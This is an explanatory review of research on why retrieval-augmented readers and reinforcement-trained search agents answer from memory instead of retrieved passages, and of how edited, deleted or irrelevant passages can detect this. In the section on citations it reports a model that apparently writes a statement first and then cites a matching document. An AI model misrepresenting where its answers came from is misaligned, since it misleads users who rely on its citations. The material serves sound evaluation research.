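# Why retrieval-augmented readers answer from memory instead of retrieved passages, and how to detect it under reinforcement learning

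## What does it mean for a reader to ignore its passages?

In retrieval-augmented generation, a retriever searches a collection of text for passages that look relevant to a question, and a language model, called the reader, writes an answer with those passages in its input. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* and distinguished two stores of knowledge. One is the collection, which its owner can inspect, correct or replace. The other is parametric memory ("memory" for short), the knowledge held in the model's weights from training, which nobody can look up or amend entry by entry. The reader can always draw on both the passages and its memory, and nothing in the basic design forces it to use the passages. A reader ignores its passages when it answers from memory even though they are in its input.

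The system that Lewis and colleagues built searches the English Wikipedia of December 2018, cut into 21 million pieces of 100 words. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", the retriever turns it into a vector, compares that with a stored vector for every piece, and returns the pieces that match best. The system then joins the question to the retrieved text, and the reader generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the question, the retrieved text, the tokens so far and the reader's weights. A passage about Paris makes "Paris" a more probable next token, but so do the weights of any model trained on much text about France.

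A search agent is a reader that also decides when to search. It writes its own query, reads the results, and may search again before it answers. It can therefore rely on memory either by skipping the search or by searching and then ignoring the results.

### One question, four cases

In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) asked four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters this same question, each time with a different one-sentence document. These documents are enough to illustrate the possibilities.

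Suppose the passage is "The capital of France is Paris." The reader will output "Paris" whether it takes the answer from the passage or ignores the passage and recalls the answer from memory.

If the reader instead gets an edited passage, "The capital of France is Tokyo," the passage and the reader's memory give different answers. This is called a knowledge conflict, and a reader that still answers "Paris" has used its memory over the passage. An irrelevant passage, such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa," doesn't contain the answer, so "Paris" can only have come from memory.

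Not every reader answers from memory when a passage contradicts what it has learned. Afendulev and colleagues instructed their models to follow a relevant document even where it contradicted their knowledge, and otherwise to answer from memory. In 92 to 100 per cent of runs, the models did so and also named the expected source when asked. The exception was one 7-billion-parameter model that often refused to answer when the document was irrelevant. But this was about as easy as the task gets, because each document was a single plain sentence and the instruction was explicit.

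Longer answers can mix the two sources. Lewis and colleagues examined how much weight their system gave each document as it wrote a quiz clue naming two of Hemingway's novels. One document carried a lot of weight at the start of each title, but after the first token the weight spread out evenly. When they gave the opening words "The Sun" to the same kind of language model without retrieval, it completed the title *The Sun Also Rises*. The document had apparently prompted the reader to begin the title, and the reader completed it from memory. Such an answer has no single source, so the four cases fit short factual answers best.

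An accuracy score doesn't show whether a reader took an answer from the passage or recalled the same answer from memory. Suppose two readers each get 100 questions, with a correct passage for every one. The first reads all 100 answers from the passages, while the second recalls 60 and reads the other 40. Both score 100 per cent, and their answers would differ only if somebody altered the passages. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) make the same point about citations in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*: a model that answers "Berlin" and cites a document naming Berlin as Germany's capital produces identical text whether it used the document or found it afterwards to fit an answer it already had.

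### Correct, supported, dependent

Discussions of this problem often confuse three properties of an answer: correctness, support and evidence dependence. An answer is correct if it is true or, in practice, if it matches a reference answer. A passage supports an answer if the passage states or entails that answer. Anyone can check this by comparing the two texts, without knowing how the answer was produced. An answer depends on the evidence if it would change were the relevant passage absent or its content different. Testing this requires an intervention.

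Each property can hold without the other two.

| Passage | Answer and its origin | Correct | Supported | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris, read | yes | yes | yes |
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris, recalled | yes | yes | no |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Paris, recalled | yes | no | no |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris, recalled | yes | no | no |
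| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo, read | no | yes | yes |
| The capital of Australia is Sydney. | Sydney, recalled | no | yes | no |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Ottawa, copied in answer to the question about France | no | no | yes |

In the Sydney row, the passage and the model's weights contain the same common mistake. The passage supports the wrong answer, but deleting the passage would not change that answer. In the last row, a careless reader answers with the only capital the passage mentions. Its answer depends entirely on the passage and is worthless, so dependence is not good in itself. People usually want an answer that the passage supports and that the reader gave because of the passage.

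In the first row, deleting the passage and altering it can give different verdicts on the same answer. A reader that took "Paris" from the passage will probably still answer "Paris" from memory if the passage is deleted, but will answer "Tokyo" if the passage is changed to say "Tokyo". Papers differ in which test they use. In *Search-G1*, for example, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) define "evidence reliance" by deletion. They remove the retrieved text just before the final answer, keep the reasoning the agent has already written, and check whether the answer changes.

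Papers also use "faithfulness" to mean different things. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the cited document was retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. They note that earlier work often used the word for support alone. A reader with a high faithfulness score in one paper may therefore be relying entirely on memory by another paper's measure.

### Training a search agent on outcomes

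In reinforcement learning for language models, the model samples several responses to a question, a reward function scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring responses more probable. This requires no worked examples of good behaviour. An outcome-only reward depends solely on whether the final answer is correct.

A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems and which DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used to train a general reasoning model. It judges each response against the others sampled for the same question. If G responses earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

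$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

that is, its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes a response more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. Say an agent samples five responses to a question, of which three are correct (reward 1) and two are wrong (reward 0). The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +0.82 and each wrong one about −1.22. In the outcome-supervised version in *DeepSeekMath*, every token of a response receives that same value, so a search query and the final answer share one grade. And if two of the correct responses read the answer in a passage while the third recalled it, all three get +0.82. When all five responses earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the group expresses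 no preference at all.

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) made this kind of training the common recipe for search agents. The model writes its reasoning, search queries and answer between separate pairs of tags. Whenever it closes a search tag, the system runs the query against a 2018 version of Wikipedia, pastes in the top three passages, and lets the model continue, up to a limit of four actions. The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, with no credit for format or search quality. The training loss leaves out the retrieved tokens, so the model learns only from text it wrote; on a 7-billion-parameter model, this masking raised average accuracy over seven question sets from 34.3 to 43.1 per cent. Jin and colleagues trained models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They used PPO by default, an older algorithm that estimates a baseline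 with a second trained network, and also ran GRPO with five responses per question. *ReSearch* (2025) also trains a search agent with GRPO, without demonstrations of how to reason.

Under the Search-R1 prompt, the model can search if it lacks some knowledge and can answer directly if it needs nothing more. An agent that answers "Paris" without searching is therefore following its instructions. It ignores its passages when it has retrieved them and still answers from memory.

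Closed-book accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly with no passages, is a rough guide to how much of a search agent's accuracy comes from its searches. Jin and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter base model on the same questions with and without a search engine. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the version with search got 63.8 per cent right and the version without got 53.9 per cent. On PopQA, which has many questions about obscure people and things, the figures were 45.7 and 20.2 per cent. Memory could in principle account for most of the searching agent's correct answers on TriviaQA, but for less than half of them on PopQA. These limits are rough because the two models were trained separately, and one may be able to answer a question from memory that the other cannot. The comparison also doesn't show which individual answers the agent recalled and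 which it read in the passages.

An agent's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to whether it used the retrieved passages, because it may use them without saying so. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, had another language model judge whether the reasoning after each search drew properly on the retrieved text. Two 7-billion-parameter versions of Search-R1 had almost the same accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries (48.0 and 48.8 per cent), but the judge approved 68.5 per cent of the first version's reasoning steps and only 24.1 per cent of the second's. The second version's final answer appeared in its preceding reasoning only about 3 per cent of the time, so its low approval rate may reflect how little of use it wrote rather than what it did with the passages.

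### Why the source of an answer matters

If "Paris" is right, a user may not care where it came from. The reasons for caring show up with other questions.

Lewis and colleagues saw a main advantage of their design in letting an operator update a system's knowledge by replacing the document collection, without retraining. This works only if the reader's answers depend on the collection. A reader that answers from memory will keep naming last year's office-holder after the new page is in place, even though it may have scored very well on every question whose answer had not changed.

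Private documents raise a different difficulty. A company's leave policy or a patient's notes were presumably never in the training data, so a model answering from memory can give only what is typical of such documents, perhaps 25 days of leave where this contract gives 28. Benchmarks built on Wikipedia are a poor guide to how often this will happen, since a model has almost certainly seen much of Wikipedia in training and can do well on them by recall. If the retriever doesn't return the right page, the useful response is to abstain, which means declining to answer because the evidence is insufficient. But when no retrieved document contained the correct answer, the system of Lewis and colleagues still answered 11.8 per cent of Natural Questions correctly, and they reported this as an advantage over systems that can only copy text from a passage. Some of those answers may have come from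 clues in the documents rather than from memory alone. Answering anyway is an advantage for general knowledge, but for a question about one particular contract it produces a plausible guess.

Users take citations as a statement of where an answer came from. Wallat and colleagues tested this with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with references. They took a short phrase for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and ran the question again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document for it in 12 per cent of cases if the document was random, and in 57 per cent if the model had previously marked it as relevant but not cited it. Wallat and colleagues take this as a sign that the model often generates a statement first and then finds a document containing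 the same words. The 57 per cent figure has had more attention than it deserves, because a document about penguins with "Emperor penguin" added at the end could reasonably be cited. The experiment also covers only one model and tests its choice of citations, which leaves open whether the answers themselves came from memory.

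## When do readers prefer memory to the passage, before any reinforcement learning?

Researchers usually study this question by planting a false answer in an otherwise true passage. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, wrote a program that automates this, using a method later papers call entity substitution. Given a question, its answer and a passage containing the answer, the program checks that the answer is a person, date, number, organisation or location. It then replaces every mention of the answer in the passage with another entity, normally one of the same type picked at random from the answers to other questions. In one edited passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan instead of Germany in April 1917. Asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the reader still answered "Germany".

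The readers were versions of T5, an older Google language model, which Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned to answer questions from a retrieved passage. They tested only questions that a reader had answered correctly from the unedited passage, and counted how often it then gave the old answer, the substitute, or something else. The memorisation ratio compares the first two counts:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

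Here p_o is the share of edited passages for which the reader gives the old answer, and p_s is the share for which it gives the substitute. If a reader gives the old answer for 17 of 100 edited passages, the substitute for 47 and something else for 36, the ratio is 17/(17 + 47), or about 27 per cent.

The ratio excludes the 36 other answers, although they may not have come from the passage either. Longpre and colleagues read 40 such answers and found that nearly half appeared nowhere in the passage. In one case the edited text gave the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" (the crazy chicken) as "Chile", and the reader answered "the oiled bird". A low ratio therefore doesn't guarantee that a reader mostly answers from its passage.

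These readers mostly recalled their own fine-tuning data. For a reader fine-tuned on Natural Questions, the ratio was 29.5 per cent on the training questions, 27.1 per cent on new questions whose answers had occurred in training, and 1.5 per cent on new questions whose answers had not. The ratio also rose with model size, from under 15 per cent at 60 million parameters to at least 50 per cent at 11 billion on questions whose answers had occurred in training.

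The type of answer also mattered. In a separate test, the program inserted entities of the wrong type, such as an organisation where the question called for a date. When a name replaced a date or number, the reader gave the original answer at least 83 per cent of the time on familiar questions. It is hard to call this a fault, since an organisation can't be the answer to a question about when something happened.

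### How poor retrieval teaches recall

The quality of retrieval during training, which a developer can improve, also changed the ratio. In fine-tuning, the training algorithm adjusts the reader's weights to make the reference answer more probable, given the question and the passage. The reader can produce that answer by copying if the passage contains it. When the passage has neither the answer nor any other clue to it, the only adjustment left is to associate the answer with the question in the weights. Since the question is the same whether or not retrieval succeeded, this association presumably also affects the output when the passage does contain the answer.

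Longpre and colleagues trained readers on passages from further down the retriever's ranking. The less often the training passages contained the answer, the higher the memorisation ratio. The ratio was lowest when the passages always contained it. Adding passages edited to contain a substitute answer, with the substitute treated as correct, also reduced the ratio, from 27.1 to 1.9 per cent on new questions with familiar answers. On new questions with unfamiliar answers, accuracy on unedited passages rose from 32.9 to 40.0 per cent, so relying on memory had apparently made the reader less accurate on these questions.

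Chen, Zhang and Choi (*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, 2022) repeated the substitution experiment with Fusion-in-Decoder, a version of T5 that can read 100 passages at once. They changed the answer in every retrieved passage that contained it. The table gives their memorisation ratios in per cent, for readers tested on either the same number of passages as in training or only one.

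| Passages per question in training | Natural Questions: answer is among them | Natural Questions: same number at test | Natural Questions: one at test | TriviaQA: same number at test | TriviaQA: one at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.5 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 34.8 | 34.8 |
| 5 | 72.9 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 16.9 | 16.5 |
| 20 | 83.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 14.5 | 13.6 |
| 50 | 86.8 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 10.6 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 88.7 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 13.3 |

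What a reader saw in training affected how often it answered from memory far more than the number of passages it had at test. A reader trained on 20 passages but given only one at test gave the old answer very rarely on Natural Questions, and much less often on TriviaQA than a reader trained on one passage.

This experiment can't separate the effect of the number of training passages from the effect of how likely they were to contain the answer, because the two rose together. Longpre and colleagues used one passage throughout, so their result is better evidence for the effect of retrieval quality. Small differences between rows of the table mean little, because each reader was tested only on the questions it had previously answered correctly.

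Chen and colleagues also showed that a reader can take its answers from the passages and still misread them. They negated every sentence containing the answer, for example by writing that the Bills, an American football team, "did not win" their division in 1995, leaving the year in place. The 100-passage reader still gave the original answer 71 per cent of the time. When they rewrote the sentences to be about the future instead, it did so 87 per cent of the time. Since this reader seldom returned an answer missing from its passages, it was probably copying a phrase of the right type from near the relevant words.

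Memory had more influence when the passages disagreed. When the substitute replaced the old answer in a random half of the passages that contained it, the reader gave the old answer to 52 per cent of Natural Questions items and the substitute to 25 per cent. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reader uses memory to break ties. Crude editing may explain part of the gap, because the preference for the old answer weakened when the alternative came from a more realistic source, such as an outdated copy of Wikipedia.

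They caution that memorisation won't stay rare if retrieval is much worse or models have far richer memories. All large models of the last few years meet the second condition.

### Contradictions that read well

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, tested eight general-purpose models, from open models of 7 billion parameters to GPT-4. These models answer from an instruction and some passages, without fine-tuning for the question set. Each model first answered the questions without passages and wrote down the background it remembered. Xie and colleagues then contradicted that memory in two ways. They substituted entities in the remembered background, and they also had ChatGPT write a new passage supporting a different answer, then used a separate model to check that the passage supported it. The model under test then chose between the remembered answer,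 the passage's answer and "uncertain".

Entity substitution leaves traces of the original passage. In one example, the edited text calls London the capital of the USA but still places the Washington Monument there, and ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." Many models kept their remembered answers when given such text, and the larger versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna did so more than the smaller ones. When given newly written passages instead, the same models mostly switched to the passage's answer. One of these passages names Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and mentions a government website and a royal palace in support.

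The two kinds of passage differ most obviously in fluency, but also in content. A new passage is written to support its answer, whereas an edited one still contains many facts about the old answer. Where a model's memory was wrong, the new passage also gave the true answer, for instance that Otto Preminger produced *The Cardinal*, so some of the models that switched were accepting a correction. The substitutions replaced exact mentions of the true answer, so they presumably covered only facts the model already had right.

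Models relied more on memory when Xie and colleagues supplied passages supporting both the remembered answer and a conflicting one. On PopQA, GPT-4's memorisation ratio was 65 per cent with one passage for each answer, and still 50 per cent with two passages against its memory and one in favour. The ratio was higher for questions about popular subjects. The order of the passages could matter just as much. Llama 2 7B's ratio was 33 per cent when the passage agreeing with its memory came first and 83 per cent when it came second.

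A passage can also keep a model from giving its remembered answer without contradicting that answer. When given one irrelevant passage, ChatGPT chose its remembered answer only 9.8 per cent of the time and "uncertain" 72 per cent of the time, although it had earlier answered the same questions from memory.

### Do three regimes explain the conflicting results?

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), a single-author preprint, presents the earlier findings as contradictory and offers a theory that would resolve them. Much of its argument depends on three figures that look different in the original papers.

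| Figure in the preprint | What the original experiments found |
|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues: readers ignored the passage about 47% of the time | Old answer 17%, substitute 47%, ratio 27%, as Chen and colleagues quote the result |
| Chen and colleagues: below 3.6% memorisation with 50 to 100 passages | 2.1 to 3.6% on Natural Questions, 8.5 to 10.6% on TriviaQA |
| Xie and colleagues: models followed a fluent passage about 96% of the time | With two such passages and none opposing: 84 to 98% on PopQA and 55 to 97% on StrategyQA, not counting "uncertain" |

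The 47 per cent seems to be a slip, because it matches the share of cases in which the reader followed the edited passage, which is nearly the opposite of what the preprint reports. The 96 per cent is about right for several models on PopQA but much too high for some models on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning. Another supposed contradiction is between a paper and itself, because the reference to "Augenstein et al." carries the identifier of the paper by Xie and colleagues. A smaller difference still needs explaining.

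According to Jeripity Venkata, when a model simply receives one document, whether it answers from the passage or from memory depends on how coherent the document is. When the model's own answer is explicitly under consideration, the choice depends on how strong its memory is, and when the instruction names the source to use, it depends on the instruction.

Coherence could explain the difference that Xie and colleagues found within the same models, but not why the T5 readers differed so much from one another. Chen and colleagues used the same crude substitutions as Longpre and colleagues, yet their ratios fell to a few per cent as the training passages improved. The preprint attributes the low ratios to the volume of evidence, but the ratios on Natural Questions were similarly low with a single passage at test time.

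Jeripity Venkata also tested five recent models on 450 PopQA questions. The preprint acknowledges that these experiments did not vary coherence. When a one-sentence false statement came just before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the false answer in 98 to 99 per cent of cases. Llama 4 Maverick did so in 95 per cent of cases for obscure subjects and 72 per cent for famous ones.

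In the next experiment, the models answered first and saw the contradiction in a second turn. Claude now adopted the false answer 85 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 84 per cent. Their rates were 72 and 71 per cent for famous subjects, and about 95 per cent for obscure ones. This suggests that the strength of the memory matters, although a model may also be keeping its answers consistent within a conversation. The main analysis doesn't control for whether the first answer was right, and first answers about famous subjects are probably right more often. The experiment didn't include a search agent that writes down a guess before it searches, but such an agent is in a similar position.

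Instructions had the largest effect. Jeripity Venkata tested the models twice on 100 of the questions, using the same false sentences each time. When told to use only the document, all five models followed it essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed it 6 per cent of the time, Claude 8 per cent, Gemini 12 per cent, Llama 51 per cent and DeepSeek V3 71 per cent.

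### The same conflict in different tasks

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) studied the role of the task more thoroughly in *Task Matters*. They used questions with two or more defensible answers and identified the one each model consistently gave. They then gave the model passages that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. If a model answered that a boulder made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction might attribute them to Mars's gravity and an absurd one to a dance party. They tested GPT-5.2 and five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

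The models copied a sentence from the passage about as well when the passage contradicted their memory as when it agreed. But when asked to answer from the passage alone, every model did worse if the passage contradicted its memory. GPT-5.2 did about 31 percentage points worse with absurd passages than with agreeing ones, the largest drop of the six models. It also had trouble when asked to ignore the passage and answer from memory. Its accuracy was then 89.2 per cent with an agreeing passage, 71.8 per cent with an absurd one and 33.7 per cent with a plausible one.

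So the same model drew on each source, memory or passage, even when its instructions excluded that source. That looks more like trouble keeping the two sources apart than a settled preference for memory. The result is also much worse than GPT-5.5's 6 per cent under the same kind of instruction. The test materials probably explain some of the gap. Jeripity Venkata used single sentences about simple facts and warned the models of errors, while Sun and colleagues used whole passages on questions where either answer could be defended. Telling a model which source to trust may therefore help less with a real document collection than Jeripity Venkata's simpler experiment suggests.

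Sun and colleagues also tried strengthening a contradictory passage, either by adding an explanation of why it differed from the model's answer or by repeating the passage until it was as long as the version with the explanation. Repetition worked about as well as the explanation, or better, when the model had to answer from the passage, and it interfered less when the model had to answer from memory. This complicates the earlier results on coherence, since a fluent passage supporting an answer tends to state it several times.

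Knowledge conflicts can also distort the measurements. Researchers often have a language model judge whether a free-text answer matches the reference, and if the reference comes from a false passage, it conflicts with the judge's own knowledge. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts with people's on 50 examples, using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.79 between GPT-4o and a person, and 0.90 between people. When they read the disagreements, they found that GPT-4o tended to favor its own knowledge.

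One example is about whether a person can treat a toothache at home. The reference answer, taken from an absurd passage, was "Yes". The tested model answered "Yes" but also repeated the passage's advice to use sandpaper and motor oil, and GPT-4o marked the answer wrong. The danger of that advice may have affected the grade as much as the conflict did, and the sample has only 50 examples. But if the bias is general, a model judge will mark down the readers that follow their edited passages. Studies that offer fixed options or match exact strings avoid this problem.

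### What instruction tuning changes

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared how often three pretrained models followed false statements in their prompts before and after instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of instructions and good responses. The statements were about sports, languages, capitals and company headquarters. A terse prompt stated a falsehood once, for instance that Russia's capital is Tokyo, and then repeated the sentence without its last word for the model to complete. A coherent prompt put the same falsehood in a short passage with supporting details. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer, in per cent.

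| Model | Terse, base | Terse, tuned | Coherent, base | Coherent, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

After tuning, the models rejected short false statements far more often but followed coherent passages almost as often as before. Qwen was a partial exception, with a drop of 12 points on coherent passages. Pandere and colleagues interpret this change as sensible scepticism towards unsupported claims.

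The result for terse prompts may not hold in ordinary use. The tuned models received plain text to continue, without the chat format they had learned in tuning. The coherent prompts also repeated the false answer several times and ended with an explicit question, so coherence was again not the only difference. The much larger tuned models in Jeripity Venkata's experiment nearly always accepted a one-sentence falsehood when a question followed it.

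Pandere and colleagues also examined the models' attention heads, small components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Some, called context heads, push the output towards the answer in the prompt, while others, called memory heads, push it towards the answer in memory. Tuning changed how strongly the heads acted, but mostly the same heads mattered before and after. Suppressing the five most important context heads cut the rate of following terse falsehoods by 83 percentage points in the base version of Gemma, 41 in Qwen and 31 in Llama, while suppressing randomly chosen heads in the same layers changed it very little. Suppressing five memory heads raised the rate by only 8 to 20 points in the base models.

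In these small base models, a few heads that read the prompt affected the outcome more than the heads that recalled the fact. Tuning shifted the balance towards memory, at least for terse statements. A tuned reader could therefore also favour memory over a true retrieved note that gives only the name of a new office-holder. Pandere and colleagues suggest adding detail to such evidence before the reader sees it, but they tested only false statements.

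## How can changing the passages show where an answer came from?

Researchers change a reader's passages in four ways to find out where its answers come from. Most experiments on knowledge conflict involve editing a fact in the passages. Researchers also ask the question with no passages, delete the passages once a search agent has finished searching, or swap in irrelevant ones. The model and the question stay the same, so any difference in the answer should be due to the passages. But each change can also affect the answer in ways that have little to do with where the original answer came from.

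An invented example shows what each test can detect. Readers A and B answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 90 right when it has the correct passages. Each could also answer 70 of those 90 from memory. A still nearly always takes its answer from the passage, while B nearly always answers from memory when it can and uses the passage only for the rest.

| What the reader gets | Reader A | Reader B |
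|---|---|---|
| Correct passages | 90 right | 90 right |
| No passages | 70 right, 10 wrong, 20 declined | 70 right, 10 wrong, 20 declined |
| Passages deleted after the search, written reasoning kept | 84 right | 84 right |
| Irrelevant passages | 45 right, 15 wrong, 40 declined | 45 right, 15 wrong, 40 declined |
| Edited passages | 5 old answers, 83 new, 12 neither | 60 old answers, 25 new, 15 neither |

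Only the test with edited passages distinguishes reader A from reader B. The other tests mostly measure how well a reader answers without the right passage, and A and B can do equally well at that.

### Asking with no passages

Removing the passages measures closed-book accuracy, which is high on many popular question sets. *LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) removed them from three sets whose questions require facts from several texts. GPT-4o still gave the exact reference answer to 41 per cent of the questions from HotpotQA, 35 per cent from 2WikiMultihopQA and 27 per cent from MuSiQue. Qwen 2.5 7B, which is about the size of the models that researchers often train as search agents, did so for 26, 24 and 9 per cent. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) points out that MuSiQue's questions were meant to be unanswerable without the text.

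Some of these correct answers will be guesses. About a fifth of HotpotQA's development questions compare two things, and a guess between two options is right half the time.

Closed-book accuracy can also underestimate what a reader has memorized. In the example, each reader declined to answer 20 questions, and it might have got some of them right if the prompt had required a best guess. A reader that always had passages in training may also do badly because a prompt without them is unfamiliar.

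A small drop in accuracy without passages might seem to show that the reader wasn't using them. That doesn't follow. Readers A and B both drop from 90 to 70, so at least 20 of their correct answers needed the passages. The other 70 could have come from either source. If D is the share of questions that a reader answers correctly by using the passage, then

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}} \;\le\; D \;\le\; \text{Acc}_{\text{with}}$$

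where the two accuracies are those with and without passages. Here D lies somewhere between 20 and 90 per cent. For reader A the true figure is near the top of that range and for reader B near the bottom, but the test gives the same result for both. It proves that they can recall most of the answers. It doesn't prove that either of them ignored the passages when it had them.

Even the lower limit depends on the assumption that a reader without passages will answer whenever it can do so from memory. A reader may decline to answer when it has no passages but answer from memory when it has some, because their presence makes an answer seem expected. The test would then count a recalled answer as one that needed the passage.

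### Why familiar benchmarks hide the problem

The more of a benchmark's answers a model already knows, the less its score shows about whether it reads the passages, because reader B's habit doesn't lower its score on the 70 questions it can answer from memory.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, measured how much of three benchmarks current models can answer from memory, and built a method called SeedRG to replace the questions. SeedRG uses a language model to map the people, places and other entities in an existing question and its passages, along with the relations between them. It then replaces each entity in the question, passages and answer with an invented one of the same type. A question about the nationality of the Hurlingham Reggae Band's lead singer becomes one about the lead singer of Mellow Vibes Harmony. SeedRG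 rejects the new version if the pattern of relations has changed. It also gives a model the new question three times without passages, and rejects the question if any reply contains the answer.

Liu and colleagues also compute how much room a benchmark leaves for retrieval to matter. They call this answerability accuracy:

$$\text{room for retrieval} = \text{Acc}_{\text{right passage}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{no passage}}$$

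This is the lower limit on D when the reader gets exactly the right passages. Each cell in the table gives the percentage for the original benchmark, followed by the percentage for the regenerated benchmark.

| Model and benchmark | No passage | Right passage | Room for retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, HotpotQA | 50.0 → 1.4 | 83.8 → 43.2 | 33.8 → 41.8 |
| GPT-5, 2WikiMultihopQA | 62.9 → 11.4 | 82.9 → 57.1 | 20.0 → 45.7 |
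| GPT-5, QASC | 75.0 → 14.0 | 93.0 → 85.0 | 18.0 → 71.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HotpotQA | 45.9 → 13.5 | 93.2 → 73.0 | 47.3 → 59.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2WikiMultihopQA | 38.6 → 12.9 | 92.9 → 78.6 | 54.3 → 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, QASC | 82.0 → 17.0 | 99.0 → 86.0 | 17.0 → 69.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, HotpotQA | 31.1 → 4.1 | 81.1 → 51.4 | 50.0 → 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2WikiMultihopQA | 40.0 → 5.7 | 81.4 → 57.1 | 41.4 → 51.4 |
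| Gemini 2.5 Flash, QASC | 77.0 → 16.0 | 98.0 → 92.0 | 21.0 → 76.0 |

Liu and colleagues summarise the original no-passage accuracy as 31 to 78 per cent, although their results reach 82 per cent for Claude on QASC. The 1.4 per cent for GPT-5 on the regenerated HotpotQA is one question out of 74. The low figures are partly due to SeedRG discarding questions that a model can answer without passages. The remaining 14 to 17 per cent on QASC may come mostly from guessing, since its questions are multiple-choice.

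Accuracy with the right passage also fell, and for GPT-5 on HotpotQA it roughly halved. Memory might have been helping GPT-5 even when it had the passage, and the automatic rewriting may also have left some passages confusing or inconsistent. Liu and colleagues argue that the questions are as hard as before because the pattern of relations is the same, and they show that scrambling the relations lowers accuracy. That shows the pattern matters, but a rewritten passage can keep the pattern and still be harder to read.

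They also argue that familiar benchmarks conceal differences between retrieval systems. With GPT-5, four systems scored between 83.8 and 86.5 per cent on the original HotpotQA, but the range widened to between 29.7 and 47.3 per cent on the regenerated version. On 2WikiMultihopQA the range narrowed instead, from between 71.4 and 90.0 per cent on the original questions to between 45.7 and 55.7 per cent on the new ones. With 70 to 100 questions per benchmark, a few answers can change these ranges noticeably.

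### Deleting the passages after a search

Cheng and colleagues use a deletion test that removes the retrieved text just before a search agent answers but keeps the agent's queries and reasoning. Researchers usually measure the share of answers that change. They can instead measure the share of correct answers lost, but this misses cases where one wrong answer replaces another.

The reasoning left after the passages are deleted may already contain the answer. In the example, 20 of each reader's correct answers depended on the passages. For 14 of them, the reader had written the answer in its reasoning before the deletion and could copy it from there. Accuracy therefore fell only from 90 to 84, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that 84 answers didn't depend on the passages. Deleting the reasoning as well would bring accuracy down to the closed-book 70. Some agents are designed to write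 such notes. For example, the medical agent in *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) writes an evidence summary before its final answer.

Abstention can instead make the test overstate how much an agent depends on the passages. An agent that finds its search results blank may report that the search failed, even though it could have recalled the answer. The test then counts the original answer as dependent on the passages because the response changed. An agent that samples its words at random may also change its answer when nothing has been deleted.

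Deleting text after the search ends also fails to show how a passage guided the search. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) gives the example of a question about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The agent's first search returned a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. The agent put her name in its next query, which found the party. Deleting the first passage after that query may not change the answer, even though the agent needed the passage to find it.

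Mukhopadhyay and colleagues deleted one document at the step where the agent first read it, then reran the search from that point. They did this for each of the 23,322 documents that a 7-billion-parameter agent read while answering 1,000 HotpotQA questions. They turned off random sampling to make the reruns comparable. They scored each deletion by adding up three effects on a common scale: how much worse the final answer was, how much worse the next query's results were, and how many more turns the agent took.

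They compared this with a simpler measure of a document's usefulness, in which a reader sees only the question and that document:

$$\text{gain} = \text{F1}_{\text{with document}} - \text{F1}_{\text{with no document}}$$

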